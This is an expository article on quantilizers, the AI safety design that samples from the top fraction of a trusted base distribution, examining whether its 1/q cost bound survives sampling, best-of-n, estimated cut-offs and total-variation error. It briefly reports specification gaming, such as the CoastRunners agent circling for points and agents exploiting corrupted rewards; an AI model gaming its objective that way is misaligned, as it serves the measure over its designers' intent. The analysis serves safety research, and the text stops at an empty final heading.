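# Whether a quantilizer's cost bound survives imperfect approximation

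## The quantilizer and its cost bound

A quantilizer is an AI agent designed to choose at random from the higher-scoring actions a trusted source might take, instead of searching for the action with the highest score. Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, proposed it in a forum post that LessWrong's *Quantilization* entry dates to 28 September 2015. Her paper, *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*, appeared in 2016 at AAAI's *AI, Ethics, and Society* workshop.

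The quantilizer is designed to address a problem with the usual theoretical model of an ideal agent, which assigns a number, called a utility, to every outcome and takes the action with the highest expected utility. The agent's choices are only as good as those numbers. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced Taylor's work, gives the example of a system tasked with making money on the stock market that has no regard for whether it crashes the market in the process. Milder failures of this kind have already happened. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, describes a program trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners that raised its score by driving in a small circle to hit the same boost repeatedly, and never finished the race. Economists call the general pattern Goodhart's law: a measure of success tends to stop being a good one when someone tries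 hard to maximize it.

Taylor's remedy is to limit how far the agent may depart from behaviour that people already have reason to trust. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, in *Embedded Agency* (2019), compare it to taking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple. The pick is very likely safe, even though nobody has checked any single apple. Picking at random from only the better-looking apples gives up some of that safety, but Taylor proved a limit on the loss. If the agent chooses at random from the best fraction q of the trusted behaviour, its expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the trusted behaviour.

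That theorem concerns an exact quantilizer. For an interesting task, engineers can only build an approximation, and LessWrong describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. How much of the guarantee an approximation keeps depends on what the proof requires.

### Definition

The *base distribution*, γ, assigns a probability to every action the agent could take. It represents trusted behaviour, such as the actions a careful person might take in the same situation, weighted by how likely the person is to take each. The *estimated utility*, U(a), is the agent's own score for action a. The *cost function*, c(a), measures the harm of action a that the estimated utility leaves out. It is never negative. Nobody specifies it and the agent never sees it, so any limit on the cost has to hold for every non-negative cost function.

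A *q-quantilizer*, for a fraction q above 0 and at most 1, ranks the actions by estimated utility and goes down the list from the top until it has collected actions with a total base probability of q. It ignores the rest and draws one action at random from the collection, in proportion to γ. Its own distribution over actions, Q, is therefore:

- Q(a) = γ(a)/q for an action above the cut-off;
- Q(a) = the probability still left over, for the action at the cut-off;
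- Q(a) = 0 for an action below it.

Several actions may tie at the cut-off. Carey orders them arbitrarily, while *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) uses a closed formula that divides the leftover probability among them in proportion to γ. The choice does not affect what follows, since neither rule gives an action at the cut-off more than γ(a)/q.

With q = 1, the agent imitates the base distribution γ. As q approaches 0, it becomes a maximiser that only takes actions with nonzero probability under γ.

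Take a trader with three options, and let q be 0.1:

| Action | γ | U | Q | Q/γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 0.70 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Buy shares | 0.25 | 2 | 0.50 | 2 |
| Buy with borrowed money | 0.05 | 3 | 0.50 | 10 |

The top tenth of the base distribution contains all of the borrowing (probability 0.05) and enough of the ordinary buying to supply the other 0.05. Dividing each by 0.1 gives the quantilizer a probability of 0.5 for each action. The last column shows the *density ratio*, which is the probability the agent gives an action divided by the probability the base distribution gives it.

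### The bound and its converse

Write E_γ[c] for the average cost of an action from γ, and E_Q[c] for the average cost of an action from the quantilizer. By construction Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q for every action. Multiply both sides by c(a), which is not negative, and add up over all actions:

E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ Σ (γ(a)/q)·c(a) = (1/q)·E_γ[c].

This is the *cost bound*. A 0.1-quantilizer has at most 10 times the expected cost of the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. The bound holds even if the estimated utility U is bad, because the proof doesn't use U and Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q under any ranking of the actions. A bad U does make the agent less useful, because the agent then picks its top fraction by a poor ranking. The bound also holds if an opponent chooses the cost function knowing γ, U and q. In the trader's case, suppose that borrowing has a hidden cost of 20 and the other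 two actions have none. The base distribution then has an expected cost of 1 and the quantilizer an expected cost of 10, which is the most the bound allows.

The converse also holds, and it matters more for approximation. If any agent's action distribution P satisfies E_P[c] ≤ (1/q)·E_γ[c] for every non-negative cost function c, then P(a) ≤ γ(a)/q for every action a, however the agent was built. To see why, suppose that P(a*) > γ(a*)/q for some action a*. If γ(a*) is positive, let c equal 1/γ(a*) on a* and 0 everywhere else. Its expected cost is 1 under γ and P(a*)/γ(a*) under P, which exceeds 1/q and contradicts the assumption. If γ(a*) is zero, let c be positive on a* and 0 everywhere else. Its expected cost is zero under γ but positive under P, which also contradicts the assumption.

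The cost bound therefore holds for all cost functions exactly when the agent's density ratio to γ is at most 1/q on every action. Exceeding this limit on even one action breaks the guarantee, however many other actions satisfy it, because the unknown cost may be concentrated entirely on that action.

Statisticians meet the same ratio whenever they use data from one process to answer questions about another. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) surveys such problems, from molecular simulation to language models. It starts from an identity which, in the present notation, says that E_P[c] is the average of (P(a)/γ(a))·c(a) over actions from γ, wherever the ratio exists. The largest value of the ratio therefore sets the worst-case factor by which expected cost under P can exceed expected cost under γ. The paper calls a bounded ratio "strong overlap"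 and treats it as one end of a spectrum. At the other end, the agent takes actions that the base distribution never takes, and the ratio does not exist.

Many methods combine imitation with optimisation by adding the two into one score and taking the action with the highest total. Carey points out that when actions form a continuum, each single action has probability zero under γ, so an agent that settles on one of them has no limit on its density ratio or its cost. Weighting the imitation term more heavily does not fix this.

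### Why quantilizing is optimal

Many distributions satisfy the density-ratio limit P(a) ≤ γ(a)/q, including γ itself, and the q-quantilizer has the highest expected utility among them. Suppose an agent obeys the limit but gives one action less than its full allowance while giving some probability to a worse one. Moving probability from the worse action to the better one, up to the better one's allowance, raises expected utility without breaking the limit. Ties aside, the only distribution that leaves no such move is the q-quantilizer, which gives the top-ranked actions their full allowance, the action at the cut-off the remainder, and all others nothing.

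Taylor gave the same agent a second justification in January 2016, one which does not mention a cost function at the outset. Let V(a) be the true value of an action and suppose that the estimate U is wrong by at most k on average, where the average runs over actions from γ. Nothing limits the error on any particular action. The agent wants the best value it can guarantee against an opponent who chooses V within that allowance. The opponent gains nothing by making V higher than U anywhere, since this helps the agent and uses up allowance. So U − V is never negative, its average under γ is at most k, and it behaves exactly like a cost function. The opponent does most damage by spending the whole allowance on the action with the largest density ratio, which leaves the agent a guaranteed value of

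E_P[U] − k·(largest P(a)/γ(a)).

For a given largest ratio 1/q, the quantilizer has the highest first term. The best agent overall is therefore a q-quantilizer, with q chosen to make E_Q[U] − k/q as large as possible. (Taylor also let the agent do nothing when even the best guarantee falls below zero.)

With the trader's numbers and an average error of k = 0.1, imitation guarantees 1.25 and the 0.1-quantilizer guarantees 1.50. Always borrowing, as a maximiser would, guarantees 1.00. The best choice is q = 0.3, where the agent never holds and mostly buys without borrowing, guaranteeing about 1.83. If the average error falls to 0.02, always borrowing becomes the best policy, with a guarantee of 2.60. So how hard an agent should optimise depends on how accurate its estimate is on ordinary actions.

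In practice, someone has to supply k. Demski and Garrabrant suggest in *Embedded Agency* that a designer choose an acceptable level of risk r and set the fraction q to k/r, but they ask how anyone would estimate the expected error, choose the risk level or obtain a trusted distribution. They also worry that adjusting q seems to improve performance until the system fails, possibly suddenly. These concerns are fair, and the theorem doesn't resolve them.

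### Density ratio, total variation and KL divergence

Two measures of approximation error are more common than the largest density ratio, which is rarely used because it is hard to estimate and often infinite. The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. The *KL divergence* of P from γ is the average, over actions from P, of the logarithm of the density ratio P(a)/γ(a). It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural.

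The trader's quantilizer Q and the base distribution γ differ most in the probability they assign to doing anything other than hold. That probability is 1 under Q and 0.30 under γ, so the total variation distance is 0.70. The KL divergence of Q from γ is ½·ln 2 + ½·ln 10, or about 1.50 nats. The divergence of γ from Q is infinite, because Q never holds and γ often does.

Now compare a different trader, P, who holds with probability 0.33, buys with probability 0.12 and borrows with probability 0.55.

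| Distance from γ | Quantilizer Q | Trader P |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| KL divergence, in nats | 1.50 | 0.98 |
| Largest density ratio | 10 | 11 |

P is closer than Q to the trusted behaviour by both total variation and KL divergence, but P breaks the cost bound for q = 0.1, while Q satisfies it. If the hidden cost of 20 is attached to borrowing, the quantilizer's expected cost is 10 and P's is 11.

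The difference in this example is small because an action with base probability 0.05 can never have a density ratio above 20. Rarer actions allow higher ratios and therefore larger differences. The example still shows that the measures can give different answers about which of two agents is safer.

A limit on the density ratio also limits the KL divergence and the total variation distance. If the ratio never exceeds 1/q, the KL divergence is at most ln(1/q), because an average of logarithms cannot exceed the largest of them. The total variation distance is at most 1 − q. Chen and colleagues show that one minus this distance equals the overlap of the two distributions, which is the sum over all actions of the smaller of the two probabilities. The limit on the ratio makes γ(a) at least q·P(a) for every action, so the overlap is at least q. The converse fails for both measures, as the example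 of the trader P shows. The Rényi divergences form a family between KL divergence and the largest ratio, and give large ratios more and more weight.

### A catastrophe with probability one in a billion

The running example is a more extreme case. The agent has a very large number of possible actions, exactly one of which is catastrophic. That action has probability 10⁻⁹ under γ and a cost of 10⁶, in arbitrary units of harm. Every other action costs 0. The agent uses q = 0.01.

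The base distribution has an expected cost of 10⁻⁹ × 10⁶ = 0.001. An exact quantilizer can raise the probability of the catastrophic action at most a hundredfold, to 10⁻⁷, so its expected cost is at most 0.1. The expected cost is 0.1 if the catastrophic action scores in the top hundredth, and 0 if it scores below the cut-off. A maximiser that ranks the catastrophic action first takes it every time, at a cost of 10⁶.

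Someone who watched a million independent choices from the base distribution would have about one chance in a thousand of seeing the catastrophic action. Much of the bound's appeal is that it covers this action even if the designer doesn't know it exists, provided that the agent actually keeps the action's probability at or below 10⁻⁷.

The exact quantilizer is far from γ in this example. Its total variation distance from γ is 0.99 and its KL divergence from γ is ln 100, about 4.6 nats, unless an action with sizeable probability straddles the cut-off. The small distances are those between an approximate quantilizer and the exact one, or between a learned base distribution and the true one. The implications of an error figure therefore depend heavily on which two distributions are being compared.

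### Premises, and where approximation enters

The proof requires that the hidden part of an action's value is never a benefit. Carey derives a bound for the case where unmeasured effects can be good, up to some ceiling b, and average at least −k under γ. The shortfall from the ceiling is then a non-negative cost with a base average of at most b + k, and applying the usual bound to it gives an expected hidden value of at least −k/q − b·(1 − q)/q. With q = 0.01, b = 1 and k = 0, the guarantee is −99, because ordinary actions may do a little unnoticed good that offsets rare harm, and the quantilizer can lose the good while multiplying the harm by a hundred. When hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or arbitrarily bad, Carey proves that only exact imitation of γ has any guarantee. MIRI lists a related limitation of Taylor's paper, which is that quantilizers do badly where ordinary actions tend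 to have very high or very low expected utility.

The bound is a multiple of the expected cost under γ, so that expected cost also has to be small. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, studied agents that observe a false reward in some states of the world. Their quantilizing agent explores and then settles in a state picked uniformly from those with high observed reward. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, and high-reward states are common enough, it loses at most about 0.06 of the achievable reward per step, while agents that maximise can lose nearly all of it. They then describe a world with one good state and one corrupt state, where one action leads to the good state and a great many lead to the corrupt one. Two standard ways of randomising over actions almost always end up in the corrupt state, while the quantilizing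 agent, which randomises over the two states, ends up there half the time. Everitt and colleagues take this as a reason to prefer careful randomisation, but it is equally a reason to choose γ carefully, because a quantilizer whose base distribution was uniform over the actions would do no better than the methods they criticise.

The bound also assumes that an action has the same cost whether the agent or the trusted source takes it. It applies to a single decision, so a long series of decisions requires a separate argument.

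The cost bound assumes that the agent samples from Q exactly. Carey tested quantilizers on two simulated control tasks and a pinball video game, and named two sources of error that may compromise the guarantee. His agents had samples from the base distribution but not the distribution itself, and they only approximated Q. Approximation can in fact enter at three points.

**Sampling.** An agent can't rank every possible action when actions are plans or paragraphs. It can instead draw a finite number of candidates from γ, score them and choose from the best. The cut-off then varies between batches, so the agent's overall distribution is no longer Q.

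The base distribution describes how a careful person tends to act, and it can only be estimated from a record of what the person did. Carey had 901 recorded runs for one task, 3,835 for another and 380 for the third. A record of that size will almost certainly not include an action with probability 10⁻⁹. A model trained on the record still gives the action some probability, but that probability depends on how the model generalises and may be far too high or far too low.

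**The trained policy.** Sampling and ranking at every decision is slow, so an engineer may train a policy, a program that maps situations directly to actions, to imitate the selection. Carey did this by training neural networks on the top-ranked runs. Developers of language models do something similar on a far larger scale. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) describes the usual method, in which training raises the score from a reward model while a penalty on KL divergence keeps the policy close to the model it started from. That starting model, called the reference policy, corresponds to γ. The penalty keeps the average log density ratio low, but the cost bound requires a limit on the ratio at every action.

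## Selecting from a finite number of samples

An agent that draws a batch of candidates and chooses among the best of them satisfies the cost bound with no error term, even though its distribution is not exactly Q.

Suppose the agent draws m actions from γ, scores them, and picks one uniformly at random from the k with the highest scores. Take any action a. The batch contains m·γ(a) copies of it on average. A copy has a 1/k chance of being the agent's pick if it ranks in the top k, and no chance otherwise. Averaged over all the batches the agent might draw, its probability of taking a is therefore

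P(a) ≤ m·γ(a)/k.

The density ratio is at most m/k for every action. If the agent keeps a fraction q of the batch, so that k = qm, this bound is exactly 1/q.

The same result follows from adding up costs. The costs of the m candidates sum to m·E_γ[c] on average. Whichever k candidates the agent keeps, their costs sum to no more than the total for all m, so a random one of them has an expected cost of at most (m/k)·E_γ[c].

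In the example of the one-in-a-billion catastrophe, let m = 1,000 and k = 10. The batch contains the catastrophic action with probability 10⁻⁶, and if the action ranks in the top ten, the agent takes it one time in ten. The product is 10⁻⁷, the same limit as for the exact quantilizer. This limit is an average over batches, so it does not bound the risk within the rare batch that contains the catastrophic action.

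The draws need not be independent, since the average number of copies of a is m·γ(a) either way. But m has to count every draw the agent could have used. An agent that throws away disappointing batches and samples again has a larger m than its designer thinks. The candidates also have to come from γ itself, not from a learned model of it.

A small batch does weaken selection somewhat. The table compares three batch sizes with the exact quantilizer at q = 0.01, assuming that no two actions tie and that each is rare.

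| Candidates m | Kept k | Limit on density ratio | Picks from below the true cut-off | Chance of outscoring a fresh draw from γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 37% | 0.990 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 12% | 0.995 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 4% | 0.995 |
| Exact quantilizer | – | 100 | 0% | 0.995 |

The percentages are also the total variation distances between each agent's distribution and Q. With 100 candidates, the agent is 0.37 away from the exact quantilizer but still satisfies the bound, because all the misplaced probability falls on ordinary actions just below the cut-off.

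### Best-of-n

Setting k = 1 gives best-of-n, which draws n samples and keeps the highest-scoring one. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, describe it as one of the most widely used ways to improve a language model's output without retraining the model. With k = 1, the factor n/k is n, so the expected cost is at most n times that of the base distribution.

The exact distribution shows where the factor n comes from. Let u be the share of base probability that ranks below a given action. The action is selected only if the other n − 1 candidates all rank below it, so when individual actions are rare, its density ratio is n·uⁿ⁻¹, the formula in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024). The ratio reaches n only at the top of the ranking. With n = 100, it is about 37 for an action at the 99th percentile and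 less than 1 for one at the 95th.

For actions that are not rare, *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact probability that best-of-n selects a given action. It is the chance that all n candidates rank at or below the action, minus the chance that they all rank strictly below it. For the trader with n = 10, borrowing has probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.40. The density ratio and expected cost are therefore both about 8, compared with 10 for the exact 0.1-quantilizer. The trader's expected utility also falls, from 2.50 to 2.37. Best-of-10 falls short of the full factor of 10 because a batch often contains several copies of the same action, and only one of them can be selected.

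### Errors in the ranking

As with the exact quantilizer, the proof doesn't use the ranking. The m/k bound would still hold if the agent kept the k lowest-scoring candidates, or if an opponent who knew the cost function chose which k to keep.

In *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*, Block and Polyanskiy (2023) prove more generally that any rule for selecting one of n independent draws has a density ratio of at most n. Choosing at random among the top k keeps the factor lower than this limit. If a programmer replaces the random choice with a rule that takes the highest scorer of the k, the agent becomes best-of-m, and the factor in the example rises from 100 to 1,000.

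Errors in the estimated utility do reduce performance, and Huang and colleagues worked out how much they can reduce it for best-of-N. They measure a reward model's error by ε², its mean squared difference from the true reward over responses from the base model. Squared error is never negative, so it can serve as the cost function. The response that best-of-N selects then has an expected squared error of at most N·ε², and an expected error of at most √N·ε.

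A term of this size appears in their guarantee, beside another that shrinks as N grows because a larger batch is more likely to contain a good response. They also construct problems where the loss grows in proportion to √N, up to logarithmic factors. With ε = 0.01 on a reward scale from 0 to 1, the term is 0.1 at N = 100. At N = 10,000 it is 1, the full range of the reward, so the guarantee rules nothing out. In their experiments on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-N rose with N and then fell. So the factor n does not justify raising n freely, even for someone who cares only about the score.

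### Estimated cut-offs

An engineer can also build a quantilizer by fixing a cut-off score in advance and having the agent draw from γ until a candidate reaches it, but this method can break the stated bound. It is a form of rejection sampling, which Beirami and colleagues call rewind-and-repeat. If a fraction w of the base distribution reaches the cut-off, every action at or above it has a density ratio of 1/w, and the agent needs 1/w draws on average. When w equals q, the result is the exact quantilizer.

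Beirami and colleagues prefer best-of-n to this method because it usually achieves a given win rate, the chance of outscoring a fresh draw, with less KL divergence. But at the same win rate, best-of-n has a larger maximum density ratio, which is the worst-case factor. A correct 1% cut-off has a win rate of 0.995, a KL divergence of 4.61 nats and a maximum ratio of 100. By their formulas, best-of-n needs n = 199 to match that win rate, which gives a KL divergence of about 4.30 nats and a maximum ratio of 199.

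Nobody knows w. Suppose an engineer intends to keep a fraction q but sets the cut-off too high, so that the agent keeps only q/5. The factor is then 5/q. With q = 0.01, the agent accepts only 0.2% of candidates and the factor is 500 instead of 100. The catastrophic action can have a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and an expected cost of 0.5, five times what the engineer promised. A cut-off that is too low keeps the expected cost within the promised bound but weakens selection.

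Suppose the engineer draws a pilot batch of 100, takes its best score as the cut-off, and then samples afresh. The chance of such a mistake, where the cut-off keeps less than 0.2% of the base distribution, is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰, or 18%. If the catastrophic action has the highest score of all, its probability averaged over pilot batches is about 1.7 × 10⁻⁶, more than 16 times the limit. The limit would have held if the agent had taken the best action from the pilot batch instead of sampling again. With a larger pilot batch of 1,000 and the tenth-best score as the cut-off, the chance of keeping less than 0.2% falls to roughly 1 in 20,000, and the probabilities of the highest-ranked actions increase by an average factor of at most 1,000/9, or about 111.

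Block and Shetty (2026), in *Partition Function Estimation under Bounded f-Divergence*, show that this difficulty is general. They compare drawing a sample from a target distribution with estimating the constant that makes the target's probabilities add up to 1. For a quantilizer, that constant is the fraction the cut-off keeps. The number of draws needed to estimate it to within a relative error ε grows as 1/ε², even when the density ratio has a small upper bound, while the number needed for a sample grows only with log(1/ε). At q = 0.01, estimating the kept fraction to within about 10% takes some 10,000 draws.

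An engineer can notice the mistake afterwards, because the average number of draws equals the factor. If an agent should average 100 draws but averages 500, its cut-off is five times too strict. A cap on the number of draws limits the factor even if nobody notices the mistake. If the agent stops after 100 draws and returns the last one regardless of its score, it has selected one of 100 draws, so by Block and Polyanskiy's result the factor is at most 100 wherever the cut-off lies. With the cut-off that keeps 0.2%, however, about 82% of runs would reach the cap and return a draw that missed the cut-off.

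### The number of samples

No way of selecting from n draws can raise an action's probability more than n-fold. This limit protects the cost bound, but it also means that an agent needs at least 1/q draws to reproduce how a q-quantilizer selects rare actions, whatever selection rule it uses. The minimum is 100 draws per decision at q = 0.01 and a million at q = 10⁻⁶.

In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, AI safety researcher Adam Jermyn argues that the number of samples required probably makes quantilizing uncompetitive with using a bigger model and training it for longer. Selection is usually measured in bits, with each halving of q adding one bit and doubling the number of samples needed. A hundred samples provide fewer than 7 bits, and a million provide about 20.

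This argument seems right about the compute needed at small q. It is weaker at moderate q, where drawing a hundred or a thousand samples may be feasible, and Beirami and colleagues find good trade-offs between win rate and KL divergence with n below 1,000. A reply to Jermyn's post suggested avoiding the repeated sampling by training a student model on the filtered samples, much as developers train models to copy best-of-n. But the student doesn't select from draws of γ, so the m/k argument doesn't apply to it.

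The theory of approximate rejection sampling addresses a harder problem than satisfying the cost bound. Block and Polyanskiy ask how many draws from the base distribution are needed for the selected draw to follow a particular target distribution to within a total variation distance of ε. When the target's density ratio is at most M, the classical method accepts each draw with probability equal to its ratio divided by M. An accepted draw follows the target exactly, and all n draws are rejected with probability at most e^(−n/M). When M is 100, 461 draws reduce this probability to at most 1%.

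If the ratio has no ceiling, or an impractically high one, their method drops the part of the target where the ratio exceeds some level and samples from the rest. The number of draws needed then depends on how much of the target is dropped, and different divergences limit that amount very differently. The exact 0.01-quantilizer satisfies all four limits below. The last column shows roughly how many draws are enough for any target that satisfies that row's limit, with ε = 0.1. It leaves out constants and, except in the first row, logarithmic factors.

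| What is known about the target | Draws that suffice |
|---|---|
| Density ratio at most 100 | 230 |
| Rényi divergence of order 2 at most ln 100 | 1,000 |
| KL divergence at most ln 100 | 10²⁰ |
| Total variation distance at most 0.99 | No number suffices in general |

Block and Polyanskiy prove lower bounds that essentially match, so a better method can't reduce the huge number of samples for KL divergence by much. A target can have a modest KL divergence from γ and still place a tenth of its probability on actions that γ almost never produces. Block and Shetty extend the upper bounds to the case where the density ratio is known only up to an unknown constant.

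A sampler can try to avoid the 1/q factor in the number of samples by building one output a token at a time, guided by estimates of how promising each partial output is, instead of discarding whole outputs. With exact estimates, the number of queries grows in proportion to the length of the output. *The Power of Test-Time Training for Approximate Sampling* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2026) proves that if the estimates may be wrong by a constant factor, the number of queries has to grow almost as the square of the length. Fewer queries can be enough if the target distribution belongs to a known and sufficiently small class. Golowich et al. use this setting to model updating a model's weights while it works on a problem.

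All these results state accuracy in total variation, and an error of 0.01 in total variation could add 0.01 to the probability of the catastrophic action, whose limit is 10⁻⁷. A sampler that picks one of n complete draws from γ has a second guarantee, because it can make no action more than n times as likely as it is under γ. A step-by-step sampler does not select from complete draws, so it has only the total variation guarantee.

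## Small probabilities of breaking the density-ratio limit

An agent trained to imitate a quantilizer does not select from draws of γ, so its construction does not guarantee a density ratio below 1/q. Its action distribution P may still be close to the quantilizer's distribution Q. How much of the cost bound holds depends on how the engineer measures that closeness.

Small proportional errors weaken the cost bound only slightly. Suppose that P(a) ≤ κ·Q(a) for every action, where κ ≥ 1. Then P(a) ≤ (κ/q)·γ(a), because Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q, and the original proof gives a cost bound with κ/q in place of 1/q. If none of the agent's probabilities is more than 10% too high, the factor for q = 0.01 rises from 100 to 110, and the bound on expected cost in the one-in-a-billion example rises from 0.1 to 0.11. Probabilities that are too low don't affect the bound.

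This condition requires P to give no probability to actions below the cut-off, because Q gives them none. Best-of-100 picks an action below the true cut-off 37% of the time, so it fails the condition for every κ, even though it satisfies the cost bound. It is therefore better to compare P with γ directly.

### Excess mass

Let M be the limit on the density ratio, normally 1/q. The *excess mass*, δ, is the total probability by which the agent exceeds this limit:

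δ = Σ max(0, P(a) − M·γ(a)).

It is also the largest value of P(A) − M·γ(A) over all sets A of actions (Liu, Cuff and Verdú, 2015, *E_γ-Resolvability*). The largest value occurs when A contains exactly the actions that exceed the limit.

Now suppose that no action costs more than C. Split each probability P(a) into the part up to M·γ(a) and the part above it. The lower parts contribute at most M·E_γ[c] to the expected cost, by the same multiplication as in the original proof. The upper parts have a total probability of δ and cost at most C per unit of probability. So

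E_P[c] ≤ M·E_γ[c] + C·δ.

The trader P from the earlier comparison borrows with probability 0.55, which is 0.05 above the limit of 0.50 for M = 10. No other action exceeds its limit, so δ is 0.05. With a hidden cost of 20 on borrowing, the inequality gives an upper bound of 10·1 + 20·0.05 = 11, which equals P's expected cost.

The two sides of the inequality are equal for any agent when the cost is C on every action that exceeds the limit and 0 on all others, so no smaller number could replace δ.

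The inequality holds for every M, but the choice of M can greatly change the bound. Suppose an engineer means to build a 0.01-quantilizer but gets an exact 0.005-quantilizer. At M = 100, its excess mass is 0.5, and in the one-in-a-billion example the inequality gives a valid but useless bound of about 500,000 on expected cost. At M = 200, the excess mass is zero and the bound is 0.2. Raising M never increases δ, so the engineer can look for the M that minimizes the sum of the two terms.

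The excess mass is different from how often the agent takes an action that exceeds the limit. The trader P takes such actions 55% of the time, but its excess mass is only 0.05. Sriraman and Block (2026) note in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that the excess mass is never larger than this frequency. Someone who knows only the frequency can therefore use it as δ, though the resulting bound may be much too pessimistic.

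Sriraman and Block also show that penalizing excess mass can yield the quantilizer. They maximize expected proxy reward minus a penalty equal to the excess mass times the top of the reward scale. Because rewards start at 0, moving probability above the limit never gains more than the penalty subtracts. The best policy is the base distribution restricted to its top 1/M by reward, which is the quantilizer with q = 1/M. If the penalty's weight is too small, the quantilizer may no longer be the best policy. In the trader's case, with M = 10 and a weight of 0.5, always borrowing scores 2.75 and the quantilizer scores 2.50.

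Liu and colleagues show that discarding information about an outcome never increases the excess mass. An engineer who compares only the topics of an agent's actions with those under γ may therefore get a figure that is too low, but never one that is too high. If the catastrophic action belongs to a topic that covers 1% of actions under γ, the agent can choose that topic at most 100 times as often as under γ. With a limit of M = 100, the comparison would show no excess even if the agent took the catastrophic action every time.

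### The same quantity in differential privacy

Differential privacy is a standard for publishing results from a database without revealing much about any one person in it. Its approximate form has two parameters, ε and δ. For any two databases that differ in one person's record, and any set of possible outputs, the probability that the output falls in the set with one database must be at most e^ε times the probability with the other, plus δ.

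With M = e^ε, this is the excess-mass condition. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026), a paper on auditing privacy, gives the smallest δ that a pair of output distributions allows at a given ε as their "hockey-stick divergence", which is another name for excess mass. Liu and colleagues trace the name to financial engineering, where a hockey-stick function is one that stays flat and then rises in a straight line, as max(0, x − M) does. Privacy requires the condition to hold in both directions, since either database could be the real one, but the cost bound only limits how far P may rise above γ.

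Privacy researchers want δ to be far below one over the number of people in the dataset. With δ = 10⁻⁶, for example, a program can pick one of a million people at random and publish that person's entire record. It satisfies differential privacy even with ε = 0, yet it exposes somebody completely every time it runs. A quantilizer raises the same issue, because an error that is small on the usual scale may be large compared with the probability of the harm.

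### Total variation error

Total variation is the special case of excess mass with M = 1, as Nuradha, George and Hirche (2026), in *Information Contraction under (ε, δ)-Differentially Private Mechanisms*, note. Applying the inequality with M = 1, and with the quantilizer Q in the place of γ, gives

E_P[c] ≤ E_Q[c] + C·TV(P,Q) ≤ (1/q)·E_γ[c] + C·TV(P,Q).

P assigns more probability than Q to some actions, by a total of TV(P,Q), and less to others, by the same total. Expected cost rises most when all the extra probability goes to actions that cost C and comes from actions that cost nothing, so moving from Q to P raises it by at most C · TV(P,Q).

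In the one-in-a-billion example, suppose the catastrophic action scores in the top hundredth, so that the exact quantilizer takes it with probability 10⁻⁷. Suppose also that an approximate agent moves 0.001 of probability from harmless actions to the catastrophic one. Its total variation distance from the quantilizer is 0.001, but its expected cost is about 1,000, compared with 0.1 for the quantilizer. That is a million times the expected cost under γ, whereas the exact quantilizer's expected cost is at most a hundred times the cost under γ.

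| Total variation distance from Q | Highest probability of the catastrophe | Highest expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10⁻⁷ | 0.1 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.2 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 1.01 × 10⁻⁵ | 10.1 |
| 10⁻³ | about 10⁻³ | about 1,000 |
| 10⁻¹ | about 10⁻¹ | about 100,000 |

The error has to fall to 10⁻⁷ before the bound is only twice the quantilizer's own limit. In general, the error term equals that limit when the total variation distance is E_γ[c]/(q·C). If a harm costs C or nothing and has base probability p, that distance is p/q. Protecting against harms a thousand times rarer therefore requires an approximation a thousand times more accurate.

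The error is added rather than multiplied because total variation measures how much probability has moved, regardless of where it went. Moving 0.001 of probability onto an action with base probability 0.1 raises its density ratio by only 0.01, but moving it onto an action with base probability 10⁻⁹ raises the ratio by a million. With a proportional error, where every probability may be at most 10% too high, an action with a probability of 10⁻⁷ can gain only 10⁻⁸.

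One can also pair the two agents' choices so that they agree in 999 cases out of 1,000, but nothing restricts what the approximate agent does in the remaining case. If harm is rarer than one case in 1,000, agreement in the other 999 is little evidence of safety.

The difference would also be hard to notice, even though one agent may be 10,000 times as dangerous as the other. Suppose an observer knows both distributions, sees a single action, and has to guess which of two equally likely agents took it. By a formula that Liu and colleagues give for such tests, the best possible guess is right 50.05% of the time.

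### Where total variation is too pessimistic

The total variation bound is tight, but only for the cost function that is worst for a particular agent. Picking one of the top 10 from 1,000 candidates gives a distribution that is 0.12 away from the exact 0.01-quantilizer in total variation distance. The bound then allows an expected cost of about 120,000, but the true limit is still 0.1 because this agent has no excess mass over 100 times γ.

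A triangle inequality from Liu and colleagues helps with agents that have both kinds of error. It implies that the excess mass of P over κ/q times γ is at most the excess mass of P over κ times Q. If that second quantity is δ, then

E_P[c] ≤ (κ/q)·E_γ[c] + C·δ.

Setting δ to zero gives the bound for proportional errors, and setting κ to 1 gives the total variation bound. Suppose an agent's probabilities are at most 10% higher than the quantilizer's, except on some actions that it takes with a total probability of 10⁻⁸. Its expected cost in the example is then at most 0.11 + 0.01 = 0.12. Its total variation distance from the quantilizer could be as large as about 0.09, so the total variation bound alone would only limit its expected cost to about 90,000.

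A single figure for total variation error doesn't separate the error that stays within the density-ratio limit from the probability mass that exceeds it, and this distinction matters most. An engineer would do better to measure the two separately, though that is harder. Training usually reports an average such as the KL divergence, which limits total variation through Pinsker's inequality. To limit the excess mass itself, an engineer may need to check density ratios while the agent runs.

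### Whether costs need a cap

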